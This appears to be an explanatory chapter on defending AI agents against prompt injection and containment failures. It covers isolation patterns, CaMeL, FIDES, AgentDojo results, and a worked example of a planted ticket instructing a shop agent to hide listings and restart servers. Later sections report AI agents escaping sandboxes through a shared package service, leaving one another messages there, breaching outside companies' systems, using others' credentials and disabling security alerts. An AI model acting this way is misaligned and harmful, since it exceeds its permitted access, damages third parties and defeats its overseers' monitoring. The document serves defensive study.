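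Users who connect tools from different makers have to check for themselves whether the tools together give an agent untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. Sometimes one tool provides all three. GitHub's MCP server could open private code, publish changes and read public issues, which anyone can write. The way to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Even displaying an image from the web can leak data, because the agent can put that data in the image's address.

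Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harm other than leaks. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an attacker tries to use a spam message to turn an email assistant against its user. The builder can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders (dropping A), run it in a test environment without real data (dropping B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (dropping C).

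The shop's agent originally had all three parts of the lethal trifecta: it read customers' tickets, queried the customer database and edited the code of a public website. Isolation has since removed that combination. The agent now sees orders without names or addresses, and the network proxy lets it reach only the staging shop and a private package registry.

Under Meta's rule, however, the agent still has all three properties. It reads tickets (A), it has access to the live shop (B), and it can issue refunds, hide listings and restart servers there (C). The kettle attack steals no data, so the lethal trifecta doesn't cover it, but the Rule of Two does. To satisfy the rule, the shop could split the work. When handling tickets, the agent would only suggest refunds and listings to hide, and a person would carry out the changes. When handling alerts, it could restart servers by itself, provided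 it read nothing that outsiders had written. That is hard to ensure, because the logs behind an alert may include what customers typed into the checkout form.

The rule is also blunt, as it would send every $32 refund for a broken mug to the staff when the shop wanted to automate these. Several research designs instead let an agent keep all three properties but prevent untrusted text from influencing which actions it chooses.

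### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

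1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller fills in the text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

If an email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, only a model that can't delete anything will read it. That model's summary may repeat the instruction, so the privileged model mustn't see the summary either. Willison allows an exception for answers that the controller can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

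Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types or pastes as trusted. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted in the attacker's prompt, so this design would have sent it straight to the privileged model.

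*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates an assistant's third-party apps from each other. When several apps share one context, a ride-sharing app can include text telling the model to inflate a competitor's fares. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model and its own isolated space, called a spoke. A central hub routes the user's requests to the right spoke, and apps can exchange data only through the hub and with the user's permission. A malicious email can still mislead the email app's model, but that model can't reach files in a cloud-storage app without going through the hub.

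In its developers' tests, IsolateGPT could do everything that a version without isolation could, and it added less than 30% overhead for about three quarters of the queries. But Ji and colleagues, who built the rival system SEAgent, found that IsolateGPT's task success fell by up to 34%, and that it wrongly blocked up to 20% of legitimate work on tasks that needed several tools. They also attacked IsolateGPT in a simulated smart home by planting text in a database that the assistant consulted. IsolateGPT's hub uses a language model to plan, so planted text that reaches the hub can steer it too.

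### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs that each trade some flexibility for safety. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
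| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; the program then combines the answers | Get its own document sorted wrongly |
| Dual model | A privileged model acts, and a quarantined model reads | Change the values that the quarantined model returns |
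| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program, which then runs on the untrusted text | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it | Influence the first step but not the later ones |

For instance, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. With plan-then-execute, the assistant fixes two calls, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A planted instruction in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't add a recipient or a third call. Context minimization guards against malicious instructions from the person making the request. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the model turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the customer's message,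 so the model writes its answer from the search results alone.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also matched the patterns to ten kinds of application. A customer-service chatbot can use the action selector, because it mostly chooses between a few replies, such as a link to the last order or to the password settings. They found only the dual-model pattern suitable for a software-engineering agent, which has to read and act on all kinds of text.

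### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and a planted line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

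Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and presented a system called CaMeL that addresses it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. It works like this:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no untrusted text.
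2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of a given type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
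5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

In Bob's case, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the meeting notes. The policy for sending email can require an address from a trusted source, and the system can ask the user about any other address before sending the email.

CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities. The policy uses these tags to decide whether to grant access, whereas the capabilities in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy grant access by themselves.

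### One malicious ticket in two agents

Suppose the shop has asked its agent to label each ticket and, if the customer reports a dangerous product, to hide the listing until the staff have checked it. A customer who ordered a mug opens ticket 9317 to report that the handle came off. Below the complaint is planted text saying that the shop's kettle is dangerous and that the agent must hide the kettle's listing and restart all the web servers.

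An ordinary agent runs this loop:

```
context = [request, tool descriptions]
repeat until the model gives a final answer:
    call    = model(context)
    result  = run(call)
    context = context + [call, result]
```

The agent's first call fetches the ticket, and the loop adds the ticket's text to the context alongside the shop's request. When the model chooses the next call, it may follow the planted lines as readily as the request. If it follows them, the agent hides the kettle and restarts the servers one after another, using only tools it has permission to use. A well-trained model may ignore the planted lines, but nothing in the loop prevents it from following them.

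With CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program like this before anyone has fetched the ticket:

```
ticket = get_ticket(9317)
label  = quarantined_model("Choose the best label", ticket.text,
                           answer = one of LABELS)
set_label(9317, label)
danger = quarantined_model("Which product is reported as dangerous?",
                           ticket.text, answer = a product or none)
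if danger is not none:
    hide_listing(danger)
```

The program contains no call that restarts a server, so that part of the attack has no effect. The quarantined model may still fall for the rest and answer "kettle". When the interpreter reaches the last line, the value of `danger` carries a tag that names the ticket's text as its source, and the shop's policy applies:

```
policy hide_listing(product):
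    if product comes from a ticket's text
       and product is not in the order linked to that ticket:
           refuse, and tell the staff
    otherwise allow
```

The shop's records link ticket 9317 to an order for one mug, so the interpreter blocks the call. The kettle stays on sale, and the staff get a note explaining why.

If an employee had asked the agent to hide the kettle, the same call would have gone through, because the product's name would have come from a trusted request. A rule based only on the tool and its arguments can't distinguish these two cases.

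### FIDES and information-flow control

CaMeL's program has to cover every situation before the system has read anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES relies on information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks actions that would send data where its label forbids.

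One label records whether the data is trusted. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Another label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, then a summary of both is only for those on both lists:

{Ann, Ben, Cleo} ∩ {Ben, Cleo, Dan} = {Ben, Cleo}

FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call. It allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the data it contains. A builder can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but letting the text of the message come from a web search.

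With these policies alone, reading one email from a stranger would make the agent's whole context count as untrusted, and the system would then refuse every consequential action. To avoid this, FIDES stores any part of a result that would change the context's label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, as in Willison's pattern. The model can still read the rest of the result.

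Some tasks can't be planned without knowing what a hidden text contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. In FIDES, the agent asks a quarantined model whether there is such a request and allows only yes or no as an answer. If the answer is yes, the agent has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without seeing the contents.

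Planted text can flip a yes-or-no answer, but that answer holds just one bit, too little to carry an instruction. An answer chosen from *n* options holds log₂ *n* bits, so a menu of eight possible tasks gives an attacker three bits. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email but refuse free text.

FIDES tracks data but not everything that someone could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent contacts a supplier only when a confidential report mentions a shortage, an observer can learn about the shortage from the contact alone. Costa and colleagues accept this gap, because closing it would mean forbidding almost every outside call once the agent had read something private.

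### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare these designs on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built to measure usefulness and security together. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, divided among the office, Slack, travel and banking agents. A typical task is to pay a bill that is stored in a file, and a typical attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 test cases:

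40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and inboxes afterwards to determine whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might mislead it too.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The task figures below are averages over the four settings, and the attack figures leave out cases that AgentDojo had misjudged:

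| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label policies | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 50% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks in both designs, and hiding text in variables let the agents complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked. Without policies, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because its model could open a variable, read the planted text and continue working. Choosing the necessary tools at the start and switching off the rest did about as well as FIDES without policies, with 20 successful attacks.

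The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company protecting a real agent doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

The results also depended on the model. With GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need, FIDES with policies completed 41% of travel tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 68%. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less performance under FIDES.

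The later version of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The two systems' scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and policies. IsolateGPT's developers tested it on other benchmarks, and Willison's pattern was a proposal with no system to test.

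### Designs from 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many systems now consist of several agents that delegate work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one uses CaMeL. They built a system with one agent that read a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

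The database agent and the coordinator correctly handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the planted text as part of a trusted request and added an email to the attacker.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. On an extended version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Task performance fell somewhat, though less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, so the figures measure only how well the plan was protected. If the shop's agent hands work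 to a sub-agent, the harness should likewise pass the ticket's text separately from the instruction.

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, but some rules concern a whole plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the program before it runs. It maps every route the program could take, and a model checker, software that tests such maps against logical rules, searches for a route that breaks a rule. In one example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks that step, CaMeLoT rejects it before the agent calls any tools and reports the faulty route to the privileged model, which can then write a better program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

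Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a plan with branches for what the screen might show, such as a cookie banner or a login page. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

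*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL's idea as a gate on shell commands, with policies derived only from the user's request. The gate produced no measurable reduction in successful attacks across five models. This was not the full CaMeL, and the result is little evidence of how CaMeL performs on other tools. But the command line is not a tool with a clear meaning, so the result fits the view of Christodorescu and colleagues that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools that have one.

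Judging by published descriptions, builders of popular agents have adopted little of this. In Codex and the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the model that acts also reads untrusted text. Claude Code works the same way, although its auto mode applies part of the idea by withholding tool results from the classifier.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works only if someone can write it before reading the data. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, most of them in banking and Slack, as tasks where the right steps depend on the data. FIDES blocked many banking tasks because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the system treats payment instructions as untrusted text whether the bill is real or forged.

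AgentDojo may also make these designs look more practical than they are, because real work often involves more such tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan and follow helpful instructions from third parties.

Nobody can write down in advance the steps for finding out why the shop's checkout fails, because each step depends on what the agent found in the last one. The agent reads a log, which points to a file, which calls a function somewhere else. CaMeL could handle the tickets, but for the investigation the shop has to let one model read everything and choose what to do next. This is safe only because the agent works in a sandbox, where it can't touch the live shop, and an engineer reviews the fix. A false log entry might still lead the agent to write a bad fix, which the engineer would have to notice.

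### False text that leaves the plan intact

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan can still put false information in the text the agent reads. If the plan is to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, one of the emails can make the summary empty or wrong. CaMeL's policies are better at keeping the summary from going to the wrong address than at keeping it accurate, because nobody can write a rule for what a summary should say.

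Attackers can also use false text to control which branch of a plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent's plan included clicking on cookie banners, so it clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. They tested defences that compare a screenshot with the page's code or use another model as a check, but attacks could get past both.

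The rival could buy a kettle from the shop and report it as dangerous. The kettle would then be in the order linked to the ticket, so the policy would let the agent hide its listing. This attack needs no planted instruction and might work just as well on a human support worker. The shop can limit it by alerting staff whenever the agent hides a listing, or by requiring reports from several customers before the agent can hide a best-seller.

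### The burden of labels and policies

Someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool that matters. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and warn of approval fatigue among users who have to decide on exceptions. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies, and he admits that after two decades of work on application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system.

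Labels are also hard to get right. Costa and colleagues assume that the readers of an email are its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it to others. They also consider treating a document as trusted once a detector has found no planted instructions in it. This would let the agent do more, but the guarantee would depend on a detector that attackers can try to fool.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that protection by labels "holds only where the tracking reaches", and that the tracking rarely reaches everywhere. For example, the shop's order records look trustworthy because they come from its own software, but they include delivery notes that customers typed. If the shop labels whole records as trusted, an instruction planted in a delivery note enters the agent's context as trusted text, and none of the policies will stop it.

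Even with perfect labels, these designs protect only against outsiders. Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, such as misreading what the user wants. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database without any instruction from an outsider. A privileged model can make the same mistake in a program it writes from an honest request, and CaMeL's interpreter will run that program unless a policy forbids the call.

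## Relying on the model's training and on monitoring as well

When nobody has planted an instruction and no policy forbids a call, preventing a mistake depends mostly on the model's judgment. Microsoft's agent had permission to deallocate the virtual machine it should have left alone. The shop's refund rule checks the order and the amount but not whether the mug arrived broken. Developers therefore also train models to act well and monitor what they do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI divides this work. Alignment, or getting a model to act as people intend, makes harmful actions less likely. Security measures limit what the model can reach, and monitoring detects trouble so that someone can respond.

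### The case for trained conduct

An agent that repairs live systems needs access that could also break them. The more varied its work, the harder it is to specify in advance how it should use that access. A fixed plan doesn't suit an investigation, and narrow permissions are hard to write for agents that use a screen or a command line. In such cases, the builder has to give the agent less work or trust the model with some of the choices.

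Boundaries also have gaps that their builders don't know about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had relied largely on the network isolation of an outside company's test environment, but someone had left internet access open by mistake. The models could reach real systems without breaking out of the environment, so only their own conduct could have kept them away.

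The models also behaved badly. Their instructions described the environment as simulated, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away the signs that it was real. They were also willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the limits in the prompt, check the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the tests as they run.

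If a model doesn't try to cross a boundary, a gap in that boundary does no harm. Suppose an agent attempts something out of bounds in one task in 1,000, and the boundary fails to stop one attempt in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, harm follows in one task in 100,000, and making either failure ten times rarer reduces the harm equally. But a model that keeps trying is more likely to get through than one that tries once, so good conduct also helps by preventing repeated attempts. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a difficult cybersecurity test, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox.

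Anthropic also argues that containment and monitoring can catch a dangerous action but don't address why the model took it. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad training can make a model try to get past its limits, but it is harder to show that good training will reliably prevent this.

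Some evidence also supports the more hopeful claim. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long-running work after the model took actions its users hadn't permitted, and turned the failures into tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real work.

### Different layers at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company changes how much it relies on each safeguard as a model moves towards release. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the model will behave, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It believes frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. The model works in a sandbox with restricted privileges, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

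Next, employees use the model for practical work, and later customers do. Each step requires a safety review. As the model's access widens, safety depends more on alignment and system-level controls. These controls include the harness, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model) and a second model that reviews risky tool calls.

This order makes sense because a model can do its training exercises in a sealed environment, while a coding agent on a customer's computer has to reach the customer's files. It also means that OpenAI relies more on alignment once the files and servers are real, so it needs good evidence of how the model behaves before it widens access. OpenAI keeps several layers of protection at every stage. After its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it concluded that it "should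 not rely on sandboxing alone".

### What a harness and a system prompt can change

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt that customers get, instead of the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

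This is a large effect for something that leaves the model unchanged. The written rules at Replit and PocketOS didn't prevent the deletions, but a rule that a model sometimes breaks can still greatly reduce how often it does harm. The effect also suggests that a model's good record in one product may not carry over to another. If the shop writes its own harness and gives the model two lines of instructions, it can't assume that its agent will behave as Codex does.

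OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "can fall" describes what is possible rather than an average. A relative figure doesn't show how much risk remains. If a model attacked outside systems in 20% of runs with the research prompt, a hundredfold reduction would still leave attacks in one run in 500. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Nobody in this test tried to persuade the model to ignore its instructions.

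Good results in tests are only limited evidence of good conduct at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives one reason, that a model may recognize a test and act differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models.

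Rare failures are harder to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 representative tasks with no failures. The tasks also have to include the unusual situations in which agents fail. Few testers would have thought to include one of OpenAI's cases, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. OpenAI has other agents search for such failures by changing the tasks and trying again. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

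### How small failure rates add up

Training has made models much better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them, they succeeded in about 5–6% of cases. Anthropic has released newer models since, but it doesn't expect any defence in the model to become completely reliable, and says that this layer "can't stand alone".

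A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but an attacker can send a thousand emails as easily as one. By the same formula as for the shop's yearly failures, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

The attacker would succeed at least once 63% of the time. After 5,000 attempts, the figure is over 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The same text sent to the same model tends to get the same result, so repeating a failed attack unchanged helps the attacker less than the formula implies. This may be why Anthropic reports a success rate of 5–6% over 100 attempts, when independent attempts with exactly a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time. Some targets may also resist nearly every attack while others are easy to attack successfully. Rounding could also explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.06% would round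 to 0.1% but give almost 6% over 100 attempts.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Someone who sees why one attempt failed can write a better one, which raises the chance of success above 0.1%. Someone who finds a text that works can send it to every company that uses the same model. If 1,000 attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker gets one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if they all succeed or fail together, there is a 99.9% chance of no successes and a 0.1% chance of 1,000. Harm is then less likely than with independent attempts but far worse when it happens, because companies that each thought their risk was small are all harmed at once.

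Accidents can cluster too. If a change in the shop's log format leads the agent to misread one alert, it will probably misread the next fifty in the same way. Access limits cap the damage each of these mistakes can do, though they don't make the mistakes rarer.

### When the user gives the bad instruction

A model's training is least reliable as a safeguard when the harmful instruction comes from the person the agent is supposed to obey. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee gave Claude Code an attacker's prompt, and the agent leaked the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

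The 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt worked, not how many phishing attempts would succeed. They also show why the formula for independent attempts can mislead, since the failure rate for this prompt was 96% regardless of the average on a benchmark.

Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Developers could train models to question any request to send out credentials, but some legitimate setup work involves sending them. If the agent had asked for confirmation, the employee, who already trusted the message, might well have said yes.

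Limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have worked because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. The file limit is more dependable, since an attacker may find a way to receive data through an approved service, as happened with Claude Cowork.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The attack had relied on tricking a person, but it could now reach agents directly. Anthropic added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

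### What monitoring adds

OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The company later concluded from its records of the incident that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a later replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach.

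Those results benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident. A case from September is better evidence. A configuration fault in the network boundary let a model in training reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running.

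An alert helps only if someone understands it and acts. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the first security incident in July didn't grasp how serious this was. OpenAI has since tightened its procedure. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

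Even a fast response is too slow for some kinds of damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a leaked password can't be made secret again. Monitoring works best when harm takes many steps or builds up gradually, and access limits can ensure that it does. If the shop caps its agent's refunds at $500 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for a week costs at most $3,500, and catching it on the first day limits the loss to $500. Without the cap, the agent might give away far more before anyone reads the alert.

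Isolation can also interfere with monitoring. Many companies use security software to monitor employees' computers for suspicious behaviour. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, that software could no longer monitor the agent's actions. Administrators can retrieve the event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A builder who isolates an agent has to plan a separate way to monitor it.

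### Where extra effort should go

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to use alignment, isolation and monitoring as overlapping safeguards. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* accepts that alignment helps but argues that further investment in controls outside the model is more likely to help. The essay says that known controls OpenAI hadn't applied would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and that controls will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in them.

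The record of that breach supports the essay's emphasis, since monitors, had they been in place, might by themselves have given people a day to intervene. But Anthropic suspects that its work removing flawed training exercises prevented worse incidents. Nobody can count any incidents that training prevented, so comparing the two approaches by their visible failures probably undervalues training.

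The shop can't retrain the model it buys, so it doesn't face the same choice. It can pick a model with a good record, use a well-tested harness and write clear instructions, including what the agent should do when it gets stuck. Beyond that, it has to put its effort into limits and monitoring. In the checkout investigation, the model can decide which logs to read and which explanation to test, while the sandbox contains its mistakes and an engineer checks the fix.

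## Does isolation hold against highly capable models?

In the checkout investigation, the shop lets the model read and try almost anything because a sandbox confines the effects. This works only if the model can't get out. Most programs never try to leave a sandbox, but some models can now find unknown software flaws by themselves. In 2026, several of these models reached systems that their testers had meant to keep off-limits.

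Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn different conclusions about isolation. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that established hypervisors and system-call filters had held in its products, while the parts it had added had failed. This suggests that a builder who uses well-tested isolation software and adds little to it will be fairly safe. OpenAI, whose models broke out of a test environment in July, concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for its strongest models.

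Both companies can be right, because Anthropic was describing individual components and OpenAI was describing a whole system, including its settings and connected services. A hypervisor can work as designed while an agent gets out through a service that someone had deliberately connected to the sandbox. So it matters, for each of the 2026 incidents, whether the model broke the isolating software or found a way around it.

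### OpenAI's shared package service

OpenAI ran its agents' code in a separate container for each run, and in most tests it meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But agents often need to install software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the containers weren't supposed to contact public package registries directly. Instead, they used an internal service, JFrog's Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet.

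Many of the agents logged in to this service with the same credentials, which let them write files as well as download packages. In May, an agent in training left a note there asking for a file it couldn't find. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. This didn't require a software flaw, but by 26 May agents had also found one that let them reach the internet through the service.

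OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents working on the ExploitGym hacking exercises. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet through another unknown flaw in the same service. OpenAI had repaired the service, but every agent could still reach it, and it could still reach the internet.

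The technical report also shows that the container boundary failed. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine in which their containers ran. When one of them tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection, but the agent reached the internet through the package service.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken over a customer's application, which didn't require a login, on the cloud platform Modal. Modal confirmed that its own isolation had held. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

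OpenAI then moved this kind of work into microVMs, removed the package service from the test environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a new design rule that taking over one workload or supporting service must not be enough to give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. High-risk workloads now have separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster, and a compromised service shouldn't be able to change its own network rules.

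### An open connection in an outside company's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

All three incidents happened in or around the test environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The environment came from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review.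 The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because the agent Anthropic used to pick out the relevant records overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no further case of similar severity.

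Irregular's environment also exposed OpenAI's models to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of them had attacked a real website because it had the same name as a fictional target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's cases a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This fairly explains how the models got internet access, but Anthropic also blames the models for acting recklessly once they had it.

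Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It now asks test partners to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's interface, and store the access keys outside the sandbox. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real tests begin. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks the tool call and ends the task.

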